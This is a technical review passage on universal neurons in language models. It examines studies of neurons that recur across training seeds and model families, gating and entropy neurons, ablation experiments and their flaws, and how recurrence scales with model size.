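This appears to contradict the 2023 Pythia study, in which each early-layer neuron responded to many word sequences and the dedicated neurons were in the middle layers. Both can be true if early layers contain some clean token detectors among many mixed neurons. Matching across seeds would then pick out the detectors, because random mixtures rarely recur. The result may also depend on details of the architecture. The OPT model with 350 million parameters applies layer normalisation after each block instead of before it, and its neurons lack the sparse, token-specific activity seen in the other OPT models.

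### Words with several meanings

A neuron that responds to "bank" in both "bank loan" and "river bank" is polysemantic if features are meanings, but dedicated if features are words. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, examined how much of the overlap between neuron activations comes from shared words. They took 407 words with several meanings from a corpus with human-labelled word meanings, and compared MLP activations for pairs of sentences whose target words shared a form, a meaning, both or neither.

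In all nine models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa divided this difference by the gap between pairs that shared both word form and meaning and pairs that shared neither. In GPT-2 small, the resulting ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. If the effects of form and meaning add up, as the data roughly support, form accounts for (1 + ratio)/2 of the combined effect, or 87% in the first layer and about 65% in the last. Much of the early effect may come straight from the token vectors, which already give a ratio of 0.71 before the first layer.

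Without using the labels for meaning, the researchers also identified neurons that respond reliably to one word form. Of these, 67.3% barely distinguished between the word's meanings, and only 0.1% distinguished them strongly. This supports treating single-token neurons as dedicated to a word form. A polysemanticity score based on meanings would count many of them as shared and understate how many dedicated neurons recur.

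The size of this error is less clear. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted a standard score to account for word form, between 6.5% (in one middle layer) and 10.4% (averaged over layers) of the neurons flagged as polysemantic lost that label. They call this a conservative lower bound, but it leaves about nine in ten flagged neurons unchanged. They also report that 18% to 36% of the sparse-autoencoder features active on these words fail to separate meanings, and they attribute this to word form too. But one of their examples is active on 232 different words and on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can hardly be a detector for any one word. A neuron or feature whose activity doesn't depend on the target word would also fail to separate that word's meanings.

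The study does not compare seeds, but it gives a clear example of a mixture that should recur across them. All the GPT-2 models split text into the same tokens, so each model starts with one vector for both meanings of "bank". A neuron that responds to both meanings can therefore easily reappear in every seed without coincidence.

### Several neurons for one feature

Gurnee and colleagues mention 105 near-duplicate neurons in GPT-2 that respond to the beginning-of-sequence marker, which opens each text. This looks wasteful if neurons are scarce, because one neuron with twice the output weights could replace two identical ones.

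Neurons may be less scarce than this suggests. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons but reads and writes vectors of 1,024 numbers, so the vectors' dimensions may be the tighter limit. In some early layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of neurons were never active on over 20 million tokens of varied text. That model's detectors also seem to be spread across layers according to the tokens they detect. No layer detects more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers detect over 10,000, and each layer detects mostly different tokens from the layers before it.

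Some apparent duplicates in GPT-2 also differ. Several neurons respond to the token "an", but they can differ in how strongly they respond when it is a whole word, starts a longer word such as "anagram", or appears inside one such as "Gigantism". Gurnee and colleagues consider five explanations for the remaining duplicates.

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, probably does little to either encourage or discourage spreading a computation over several neurons. Splitting a ReLU neuron into two copies can leave the penalty unchanged. If the neuron's input and output weights both have length 3, its penalty is proportional to 9 + 9 = 18. Two copies with input and output weights of length 2.12, and biases scaled to match, produce the same total output, and their penalties also add up to 18. GELU is close to ReLU for strongly active neurons, so splitting them probably changes the penalty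 little.

The GPT-2 models apply dropout to the output of the MLP layer, which removes the same entries from the contributions of two identical neurons. A spare copy therefore lacks the benefit it would have if training randomly switched off individual neurons.

Some universal neurons may be leftovers that were useful earlier in training and then became stuck, but their usually large weights are evidence against this. Weight decay should gradually shrink a neuron that no longer reduces the loss.

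**Different rare features.** Two neurons may share a common feature but differ in their rare ones, in which case neither is dedicated.

**Ensembling.** Several neurons may compute the same feature with independent errors. Averaging k such neurons divides the variance of the error by k. This would fit the importance prediction, since accuracy matters more for an important feature. The toy models do not include this possibility, because a feature with a full dimension has no interference and so gains nothing from a second dimension.

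Gurnee and colleagues looked for literal copies by comparing each neuron's input weights, and separately its output weights, with those of the model's other neurons. Very few neurons had a near-identical partner, which the researchers take as support for the last two explanations. But universal neurons had much more similar partners than other neurons did, so the researchers caution that these effects may be fairly small.

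Weight similarity cannot separate the two explanations. If two neurons read the same feature direction, and each also reads its own unrelated direction of equal length, their input weights have a cosine similarity of only 0.5. This is true whether the unrelated part responds to a recognisable rare feature or to diffuse interference from many features. Examining the tokens on which the two neurons' activations differ would be more informative. If those tokens had something in common, the neurons would be mixtures, whereas tokens with no clear pattern would point to an ensemble.

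*Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT 2* proposes that pairs of nearly identical position neurons can encode relative token information in the small difference between them, much as twisted-pair cables carry a signal in the difference between two wires. The post leaves the demonstration to a later one.

Duplicates also mean that the number of universal neurons can exceed the number of recurring features. If all 105 neurons for the opening marker are among the 1,253 universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, about 8% of the universal neurons respond to the same feature. GPT-2 small has a larger share of universal neurons and more similar weights, so part of its higher share may come from extra copies rather than extra recurring features.

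The 105 neurons are puzzling. Nothing comes before the opening marker, so its vector in a given layer is the same in every text, and an ensemble would have no varying errors to average out on that token. The researchers also left the marker out when they computed correlations, so these neurons must have matched because of their behaviour on other tokens, which makes it doubtful that the marker is their only feature.

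## Neurons that switch or scale other components

Grouping neurons by what they respond to does not show how they affect the rest of the model, so Gurnee and colleagues also examined output weights. They found neurons that seem better described by what they do than by what they respond to, and compared these to motor neurons in the nervous system. Some of these neurons control other components, which is the role the gating prediction concerns.

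Most neurons simply add to the token's vector, whereas a gating neuron mainly switches or scales what other components do. If c is another component's contribution and a is the neuron's activation, the difference is

adding: c + a × w_out

gating: g(a) × c

An adding neuron has the same effect whatever c is, while a gating neuron has no effect when c is zero and a large effect when c is large.

### Why a switch might need its own neuron

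The argument for giving a switch its own neuron is that an error in the switch affects every component it controls. In a calculation made for this reference, a gate g multiplies the sum of m independent components, each with mean 0 and mean square 1. If interference changes g by e, the average squared error is m × e². The same change to a single component, with the gate at 1, produces an average squared error of only e². Interference in a gate that controls 100 components therefore produces 100 times as much squared error. In the toy models, this would count as higher importance, which did not always give a feature its own dimension.

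A network can also protect a switch from interference without dedicating a neuron to it. For example, a later neuron could compute ReLU(n + 2g − 2), where n is 1 if the last few tokens look like a certain German phrase and g is 1 if the text is German. This neuron is active only when both are true. If interference raises g from 0 to 0.4 in an English text, the pre-activation is at most −0.2, so the neuron stays inactive. In a German text, though, raising g from 1 to 1.2 can change the output from 1 to 1.4, so the threshold blocks interference only when the switch is off.

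The gating argument is a conjecture, and the closest published arguments differ from it. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) argue that context features get dedicated neurons because they are important and hard to represent with shared neurons. Neither reason depends on the features controlling anything.

A hypothetical example in the same paper's appendix comes closer. In it, 100 neurons each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Later layers could tell the two apart if the model also had a context feature for the type of text. An error in that feature would make all 100 neurons ambiguous at once, but the researchers do not argue that the context feature needs its own neuron.

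The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values also use inhibition as a form of control. One neuron carries two features with unequal weights, so the first feature interferes heavily with the second, while the second has little effect on the first. Another neuron strongly inhibits the second feature's output when that interference would occur, and the final ReLU sets the resulting negative value to zero. This inhibition reduces the harm from sharing a neuron, but the experiment does not test whether inhibiting neurons are more likely to be monosemantic.

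### Turning an attention head off

The clearest gating neurons in GPT-2 act on attention heads. For each token, a head computes a query, and compares it with a key from that token and each earlier one. A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is then

o = Σ_s A_s × W_O v_s

where A_s is the weight on token s, v_s is the information the head reads from that token, and W_O maps it back into the model's main vector.

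A head's attention weights add up to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing, but it can attend to the marker that opens the text. The marker's contribution W_O v is the same in every text, so it carries no information about the content. It is also small. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the median head of GPT-2 medium, its norm is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. Most heads therefore output almost nothing when they attend to the marker.

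Suppose the other tokens would together produce an output of norm 1 if they received all the attention. The output then shrinks as follows.

| Attention on the opening marker | Weight left for other tokens | Largest possible output norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.06 |

A neuron in an earlier layer can control this by changing the head's query. To find candidates, the researchers scored every pair of neuron and head:

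h = w_outᵀ W_Qᵀ k_BOS

Here w_out is the neuron's output weights scaled to length 1, W_Q is the matrix that produces the head's queries, and k_BOS is the key of the opening marker. A positive score suggests that activating the neuron increases attention to the marker and so deactivates the head, and a negative score suggests the opposite.

A neuron can have a positive h without affecting attention, because attention depends on differences between tokens' scores and the neuron may raise them all equally. The researchers therefore tested candidates by path ablation, which removes a neuron's contribution from the input of one head and leaves its other effects in place. They did this at randomly chosen tokens in the second half of the text, since short contexts can distort attention.

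The main example is neuron L4.3594, in the fifth layer (numbering starts at zero), which has the highest score of any neuron in its layer for head L5.H0 in the sixth. When the neuron was active, removing its contribution reduced the head's attention to the marker and increased the norm of the head's output, so the neuron normally reduces that output. The experiment establishes this gating effect but not its importance, because it did not measure how the effect changes the model's predictions.

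Three of the five further examples are neurons in one layer that all act on the same head. This fits poorly with having one dedicated neuron per switch, although each of the three might respond to a different reason for turning the head up or down. The softmax partly protects a silenced head from interference. Lowering the marker's scaled score by 0.5 reduces its share of attention from 50% to 38%, but only from 99% to 98.4%.

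### Scaling or shifting the predictions

Entropy neurons scale all the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token, together. At the end of GPT-2, layer normalisation divides the token's vector by its standard deviation, and the unembedding matrix W_U then converts the result into logits. An entropy neuron can add a large component to the vector in a direction that W_U maps to nearly zero. This component has little direct effect on the logits, but it increases the standard deviation, so normalisation shrinks the vector's other components and therefore the logits.

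Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron doubles the standard deviation, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident. The entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, rises from 0.44 to 0.83.

Gurnee and colleagues' first example is the large-norm neuron from their search for important neurons. Its direct effect on the logits varies less from token to token than that of any other neuron in GPT-2 medium. Because it is in the last layer, the only later component it can act on is the final normalisation. Fixing its activation at higher values increased the normalisation scale and the entropy much more than doing the same to 20 random neurons. A neuron in the previous layer writes in nearly the opposite direction and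 has the opposite effect. The researchers also saw cases in which a higher activation of the first neuron lowered the entropy, so the mechanism may be more complicated.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism on natural activations in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, first with the normalisation scale free to change and then with it held fixed. In GPT-2 small, the two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, most of the effect disappeared when the scale was fixed. The researchers also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

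Stolfo and colleagues also found that W_U gives almost no weight to about a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small's vectors, and that entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these dimensions. Training has kept them nearly free of direct effects on the output, even though the model has far more tokens than dimensions to represent them. This is some of the best evidence that a scaling function can get its own dimensions. The toy models predict something closer to this than to a dedicated neuron. But the dimensions may also serve another function, since the paper cites earlier work that links them to attention on the opening marker.

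It is less clear whether an entropy neuron represents one feature, such as "the model is probably overconfident", or adds up several unrelated warning signs. One of the six responds strongly to repeated text, where the model predicts that an earlier sequence will continue. When Stolfo and colleagues prevented its activation from rising above its usual average on repeated passages, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. Disabling attention heads that detect repetition reduced the neuron's activation. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

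Prediction and suppression neurons also act on the output, but by adding to the logits. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, while a suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set, such as tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all universal neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 medium belong to one of these three types. In all five seeds, prediction neurons become more common after about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. These neurons shift particular logits without scaling other contributions, so they are not gating neurons. Gating can therefore explain at most a small part of the recurrence in late layers.

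### Context neurons as switches

Context neurons are more promising candidates, because the right way to continue a phrase often depends on the kind of text. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found such neurons in Pythia models, including one for the programming language Go that was active on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages that use it. A neuron like this could let later layers treat the same token differently depending on the context. These neurons don't match human categories exactly. Many code neurons are inactive on comments, and the French neuron also responds to French names in non-French text.

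Setting a context neuron to zero made predictions worse in its own context and barely affected other contexts. Removing a single neuron raised the loss on French sequences by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This selectivity is weaker evidence for a switch than it seems, because a neuron that is close to zero outside French text will have little effect there when set to zero, whether it enables other components or simply makes French words more likely.

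Separating these possibilities takes a different experiment. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, carried one out on a German neuron in the fourth layer of Pythia 70M. They fixed the neuron at its average activation on English text and compared two cases:

- To measure the direct effect, they restored all later components to their normal activations, so that only the neuron's own contribution to the output changed.
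- To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone but gave the later components the activations they would have had without its German signal.

The neuron directly made common German tokens more likely and indirectly enabled later neurons to recognise and continue German phrases. Both effects were large, and losing them together raised the loss on German text by more than 10%. On 189 three-token sequences, losing the German signal more than doubled the loss, mostly through the indirect effect. The researchers had selected these sequences because they depended on the neuron, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to German phrases in general. But the result does show that one neuron can both add to the output and control other components.

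The phrase detectors do not correspond to individual neurons, but one neuron separates German from English very well. The gating argument would predict this arrangement, in which a clean switch controls many features in superposition. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the switch reduces interference by keeping unrelated text from activating the phrase detectors.

The order in which the parts formed suggests that the dedicated neuron did not originally form to control other components. Early in training, the neuron already distinguished German from English well, but removing it had a negligible effect on how well the model predicted the phrases. The model learned the phrases separately and came to depend on the neuron only later, without a matching improvement in predicting them. Control may have helped to preserve the neuron, since most other German detectors that formed early soon disappeared.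 Most of the 229 neurons that were accurate German detectors at some point in training had no noticeable effect when removed, so accurate detection is poor evidence that a neuron controls anything.

### Whether the same role means the same neuron

The evidence that these roles recur is mostly separate from the evidence that individual neurons recur. Researchers identified attention and entropy neurons by their weights, not by matching activations across seeds, and then tested them by intervention.

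| Role | Evidence that the role recurs | Reported overlap with universal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Turning attention heads up or down | Several examples in one GPT-2 medium model | Some, with no count |
| Scaling all logits | Examples in several model families | Some, with no count |
| Predicting, suppressing or partitioning tokens | Similar distribution over layers in five seeds | Almost all universal neurons in later layers |
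| Switching on context-specific computations | One detailed case in Pythia 70M | None for the switching role |

The only statement about overlap for the first two roles is Gurnee and colleagues' remark that some universal neurons play them. GPT-2 also has universal context neurons, but the Pythia result doesn't show whether they control later layers in the same way.

A role can recur across seeds without any matching neuron. Different seeds could divide the scaling of the logits differently among several neurons, since the normalisation depends only on the total they write. Entropy neurons may also respond to the model's own uncertainty, and the tokens a model is uncertain about vary with the seed, so their activations could correlate only moderately even if they did the same job. Conversely, two neurons with matching activations might have different output weights and control different things.

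A direct test would be to measure how strongly each neuron in GPT-2 controls other components, without looking at its excess correlation, and then check whether the strongest gating neurons are universal more often than other neurons. If gating were unrelated to universality, about 2.5 of 200 such neurons in GPT-2 medium would be universal, given the overall share of 1.27%. The comparison should use other neurons in the same layer with similar weight norms. Universal neurons tend to have large norms, and the search for entropy neurons selects for large norms, so entropy neurons could often be universal for that reason alone.

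Finding gating neurons systematically is the harder part because existing searches cover only a few specific mechanisms. A possible starting point is *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, in which Arora, Wu and colleagues found that individual neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as the directions learned by sparse autoencoders, and built a method for tracing causal circuits through neurons. Applying such a method to models trained from several seeds could show whether neurons that act through other components recur more often than neurons that act directly on the output.

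## Removing recurring neurons and following them through training

If universal neurons carry important features, removing them should harm a model more than removing comparable neurons. Their large weights are only indirect evidence that they matter. Nandan and colleagues removed the neurons from GPT-2 small and measured the effect at three points in training, so their study also gives some idea of when universal neurons form and whether they last.

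### How early the neurons form

The study used five of the Stanford copies of GPT-2 small, saved after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of their 400,000 training steps. At each checkpoint, the researchers matched copy a separately with each of the other four, using 5 million tokens from the Pile. The table shows the average percentage of neurons that passed.

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
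|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The share grows by about a fifth at every threshold, and most strongly in deeper layers. The increase had nearly stopped by the second interval, although Nandan and colleagues call it steady. At the 0.5 threshold, the share rose by 0.82 percentage points before step 200,000 and by only 0.15 afterwards.

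The first checkpoint already has 83% as many universal neurons as the last, so most of them form in the first quarter of training. The study has no earlier checkpoints to show when in that quarter they form. Quirke and colleagues found that most of the German detectors that formed early in Pythia 70M soon disappeared. If GPT-2 has a similar turnover, it could end well before step 100,000.

After that point, over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. Given the shares in the table, a neuron that was universal at step 100,000 was at least 40 times as likely to be universal at step 200,000 as one that was not. Persistence was lowest in layers 2 to 5, counting from zero, and above 90% in the last two layers.

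The true stability may be even higher. At step 100,000, 58% of universal neurons had an excess correlation between 0.5 and 0.6, so a small change could drop many of them from the group. But the researchers checked only that a neuron passed the threshold at both checkpoints. A neuron that switched features in between would count as persistent if both features had a counterpart in the other model. Correlating each neuron with its own earlier version would rule this out.

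Nandan and colleagues take persistence as a sign that the neurons encode features relevant to the task. It could equally mean that the neurons are stuck in a role that no longer matters much, and only an intervention can distinguish the two explanations.

### What removal did to the predictions

To remove a neuron, the researchers set its output to zero while the model ran. They then measured two things. The change in loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution before and after:

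KL(P‖Q) = (1/|T|) Σ_t Σ_x P_t(x) log [P_t(x) / Q_t(x)]

Here P_t(x) is the probability that the intact model gives to token x at position t, Q_t(x) is the probability after removal, and T is the set of positions.

Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and removal changes these to 70%, 10% and 20%. If the first token is the correct one, the loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.07. KL divergence therefore detects any change in the predictions, including changes that do no harm or even help. The loss is the more relevant measure for the importance prediction.

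Removing all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially and raised the loss, whereas removing all the others had a minimal effect on either. This held at every checkpoint and with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. When the researchers removed neurons from one layer at a time, removing universal neurons again had the larger effect, and removing those in the first layer had by far the largest.

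### A result that is too strong

Taken literally, this means that GPT-2 small would perform almost as well without 94% of its neurons. At step 300,000, about 2,100 of its 36,864 neurons are universal and about 34,800 are not. The input and output weights of the non-universal neurons make up about 53 million parameters, or 43% of the model's total. Deleting them with almost no loss of performance would be a remarkable result in language model compression, but the paper does not comment on this. The implication is stranger at the 0.6 threshold, because the MLP layers' contribution to performance would then come almost entirely from fewer than 900 neurons.

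Other evidence makes this hard to believe. Kong and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B clearly worse at reasoning and comprehension with a much milder change to the most Gaussian 40% of its neurons. The models differ, but it would be odd if GPT-2 small, which has far fewer neurons, could do without a larger share of them.

The experiment appears to have removed all the non-universal neurons, since the results and the appendix repeatedly say so and the paper never mentions matching the size of the universal group. There is some room for doubt, because the methods section calls the non-universal neurons a "control", which might suggest a sample of equal size. The paper presents the ablation results only as graphs and links to no code. It is also unclear which models the researchers ablated, since copy a is the only reference in the methods section, while the appendix averages the layer-by-layer effects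 over five models.

Unequal group sizes alone would strengthen the conclusion, because removing the smaller group did more damage. But removing the larger group had an implausibly small effect. Either the control group was smaller than the paper describes, the procedure did not remove the intended neurons, or GPT-2 small can do without most of its MLP neurons, which seems the least likely explanation. If the control group was a sample of equal size, the study is reasonable evidence that universal neurons matter more as a group, but it deserves little weight until someone repeats the experiment with published code.

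### Zeroing, the first layer and spare copies

Even a correct version of the experiment could mislead, because the damage depends on what replaces the neuron's activation. If the activation has mean m and variance σ², setting it to zero causes a mean squared change of m² + σ², while setting it to its mean (mean ablation) causes a change of only σ². Zeroing therefore removes a constant offset as well as the information the neuron carries about the text.

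For a neuron that has an activation of 2 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, zeroing and mean ablation are almost equivalent, with mean squared changes in activation of 0.0400 and 0.0396. For a neuron with a mean activation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the changes are 0.29 for zeroing and 0.04 for mean ablation. Universal neurons mostly resemble the first case, while the neurons that are active on nearly all tokens, which are not universal, resemble the second. Zeroing should therefore exaggerate the damage from removing non-universal neurons, which makes their reported lack of effect even more puzzling.

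The first layer raises a different problem, because an error there can spread through the eleven later layers, whereas an error in the last layer affects only the output. Removing first-layer neurons would therefore have large effects even if they carried unremarkable features. Nandan and colleagues infer that the universal neurons in this layer encode critical low-level information, which fits the idea that single-token neurons extend the token vectors. But if the first layer accounts for most of the total damage, the total is weak evidence about the syntax and context neurons in later layers.

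Comparing neurons within a layer avoids this problem but not the effect of duplicates. Suppose five neurons contribute equally to one signal, and harm grows with the square of the error, as it roughly does for small errors. Removing one neuron then does 1/25 of the harm of removing all five, so five separate removals add up to only a fifth of the harm from removing the group. Universal neurons have more similar partners than other neurons do. Removing all of them at once removes a signal along with its spare copies, whereas removing a random sample of other neurons would leave most spare copies in place.

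Qin et al. (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, report an extreme case of such dependence in much larger models. Disabling part of a small critical set had little effect, but disabling the whole set made the predictions collapse. In a model with 72 billion parameters, that set had only three units. The units belong to the matrix that writes the MLP's output, so they are not quite neurons in the sense used here. The result still shows that one cannot divide the damage from removing a group evenly among its members. Most of the harm from removing 2,100 universal neurons could come from a few of them, such as neurons that respond to the opening marker and so affect how attention heads switch off.

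### A neuron's effect and a feature's importance

In the toy models, the researchers set each feature's importance before training begins. Ablation instead measures the effect of one component in a network that has already learned how to store its features. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that studies often use the resulting change in performance as the measure of a component's importance. That is a sensible definition for components, but testing the theory requires measuring the importance of the features they represent.

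The difference matters most when comparing dedicated neurons with shared ones. For example, two networks might represent the same sixteen equally important features, which never occur together and each have a value of 1 on a fraction p of tokens. One network gives each feature its own neuron. The other spreads each feature evenly over sixteen neurons, and its later layers combine them to recover the feature. If we ignore the activation function, removing one neuron has the following effects.

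| | Own neuron | Spread over sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens affected | p | 16p |
| Squared error on each of those tokens | 1 | 1/16 |
| Average squared error | p | p |
| Largest error in any one feature | 1 | 1/16 |

The average squared error is the same, which supports using ablation to compare importance. But a real network may not respond to errors in proportion to their size. If later neurons have thresholds that filter out errors of 1/16, removing a neuron from the second network has no effect, while removing one from the first still destroys a feature. Dedicated neurons would then look more important even though all sixteen features matter equally. A large ablation effect could therefore result from dedication rather than cause it.

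The average increase in loss after ablation also combines how often a feature matters with how much it matters. If removing one neuron raises the loss by 0.5 on 1% of tokens and removing another raises it by 0.01 on 50% of tokens, both raise the average loss by 0.005. But in the quadratic model, the second neuron's feature is the better candidate for a dedicated neuron because it is more frequent.

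### A fairer comparison

A better experiment would start from the neurons that count as universal under the original averaged score, about 1,530 in GPT-2 small, or roughly 128 per layer. For each layer, the researchers would draw many random groups of non-universal neurons, each the same size as that layer's universal group. They would then replace the activations in each group, including the universal one, with their averages and record the loss on each token. If the importance prediction is right, replacing the universal group's activations should raise the loss more than doing the same to nearly any of the random groups in its layer.

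Whether to match the groups on weight norm as well depends on the purpose. Universal neurons have large norms, and if important features lead to large norms, matching would remove part of the effect under test. Both comparisons would be useful, since the unmatched one shows whether universal neurons matter more and the matched one shows whether universality helps predict importance once weight norm is accounted for.

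The experiment should also report each family separately, as Nandan and colleagues suggest for future work. A large effect for neurons that detect commas and a negligible one for neurons that respond to Canadian places would mean something different from a moderate effect for both. Removing neurons one at a time, then in random halves of each family, then all together would show how much the remaining neurons compensate for the missing ones. Token-by-token losses would distinguish frequent small effects from rare large ones and show whether the harm occurs where the feature is present.

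This would still test neurons rather than features. A closer test of the theory would have to remove each feature wherever the network stores it and compare the harm from removing features in superposition with the harm from removing features that have their own neurons.

### Neurons that matter for one task

In 2026, Arora and colleagues started from a task and looked for the neurons that were causally important for it, without asking whether those neurons recur. Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". The score is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

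They ranked neurons by an estimate of each one's contribution to this difference. The estimate multiplies the change in a neuron's activation, when the subject switches between singular and plural, by the effect that a small change in the activation would have on the score. They then tested the highest-ranked neurons, called the circuit, with mean ablation in the original model:

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit intact − score with all neurons ablated) / (score of the full model − score with all neurons ablated)

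Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and the other neurons intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, a full model might score 4 and a fully ablated one 0. If the circuit alone scores 3.8 and everything except the circuit scores 0.2, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect values. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because the researchers counted the same neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller. Neurons looked worse in earlier work partly because it used the entries of the MLP's output vector. These entries come after the activation function and a further matrix, so they have no privileged basis. Circuits built from them were about 100 times larger.

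This result shows that a model can still do one narrow task after losing well over 99% of its neurons' information, if the lost activations are set to their average values. Ordinary text requires a vast number of such abilities, each with its own few neurons, so it doesn't follow that GPT-2 could do without the same 94% of its neurons on every token.

Individual neurons can also have clear effects. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues gave the chat version of the model 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with large contributions and sorted 23 that had meaningful descriptions into six groups. Scaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group did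 not change the top answer, although its neurons had ranked highly and had plausible descriptions. For most of the 50 questions, scaling a single neuron in the 24th layer switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

None of this requires the neurons to be universal. The model from every seed may need a way to get from a state to its capital, but one could use a single neuron where another uses three, or could combine the step with different features. Each of these neurons would matter in its own model but have no match in the other. A sparse circuit also doesn't prove that its neurons are dedicated. Tests on sentences built from a few templates show only what a neuron does in those sentences, and the same neuron might serve unrelated purposes in a recipe or a computer program.

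Architecture may also matter. Each neuron in Llama's MLP layers multiplies two signals together, unlike those in GPT-2, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this may let a model represent more features while keeping its activations sparse. GPT-2's neurons may therefore form less compact circuits.

Researchers could test the importance prediction directly by tracing circuits for the same set of tasks in each of the five copies of GPT-2 small and counting how many of the highest-ranked neurons are universal. If causal importance were unrelated to universality, about 8 of every 200 would be universal, based on the overall share of 4.16%, with some adjustment for differences between layers. A much higher number would support the prediction without the need to remove neurons in bulk. A number near 8 would suggest that the neurons each copy depends on most for these tasks are largely specific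 to that copy.

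## How the recurring fraction changes with model size

About 4.2% of neurons in GPT-2 small are universal, compared with 1.3% in GPT-2 medium. The count also falls, from about 1,530 to 1,253, although GPT-2 medium has 2.7 times as many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universality may decline with model size, citing a finding by Bills and colleagues that larger models have fewer neurons with good natural-language explanations. They left the question open because they had no larger models trained from several seeds.

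In June 2026 Dravid and colleagues extended the search to models with up to 30 billion parameters. Larger models had more recurring neurons, but these made up a smaller share of all neurons and were more selective. However, these models differ in much more than their seed.

### Matching neurons across model families

The study used base models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with about 40,000 to 2 million neurons each. It paired models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia-160M with GPT-2 small, or OPT-30B with Qwen2.5-32B, so the models in each pair differ in architecture and training data as well as initial weights.

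The two models can also split text into different tokens. The researchers therefore divided the text only where both models had a token boundary, and averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens in each piece. They then correlated every pair of neurons over about 10 million tokens from the Pile. Two neurons match if each is the other's most similar neuron anywhere in the other model.

| | Excess correlation | Mutual nearest neighbours |
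|---|---|---|
| What differs between the models | Seed | Family, and with it data and architecture |
| Minimum correlation | 0.5 above the baseline | None |
| Baseline in the score | Randomly rotated layers | None |
| Partners | Several neurons can share one | One each |
| Number of other models | Average over four | One, or two in the stricter comparisons |

Requiring a mutual match limits the effect of duplicates. If five neurons in one model all resemble a single neuron in the other, only one of them counts.

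The lack of a minimum correlation is a weakness, because a pair with a correlation of 0.3 counts as a match if neither neuron has a better partner. If the correlations were independent random numbers, about half of all neurons would have a mutual partner by chance. Two controls show that this does not happen in real networks. Untrained networks produced few matches, and shuffling the text positions in one of two trained models left only about 20 to 100. Neither control showed a trend with model size.

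However, shuffling removes every relation between the models, including broad ones such as a shared tendency to respond to common words, so this control cannot separate precise matches from weak, generic ones. The rotated baseline, unlike shuffling, tests whether single neurons match better than random mixtures of neurons.

### More matches but a smaller share

Dravid and colleagues fitted the number of matches as a power of the number of neurons, with exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7. Doubling the number of neurons thus increases the number of matches by 41% to 62%, but reduces the share of neurons that match by 19% to 29%. If the same fit held from 40,000 to 2 million neurons, that share would fall to between a third and a seventh of its original value.

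The exponents stayed below 1 when the researchers counted two neurons as a match if each was among the other's several nearest neighbours, and when they required a match in three families. The power-law form is less certain than the direction of the trend. The fits explain about 99% of the variance, but each curve has only three to six model sizes, and a straight line through three points on logarithmic axes can fit many smooth trends that well.

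Image models gave similar exponents, except for the DINOv3 family, where matches did not rise steadily with size. DINOv3's training pushes intermediate representations to keep statistics from earlier in training, and the researchers suspect this changes how features are arranged over neurons. If they are right, the training objective can override the effect of size.

### Whether the matched neurons become more selective

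For language models, the researchers measured selectivity from a neuron's output weights. They computed the cosine similarity between those weights and the unembedding vector of every token, then took the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of these values. The score is high if the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. The average score rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed near zero for the others.

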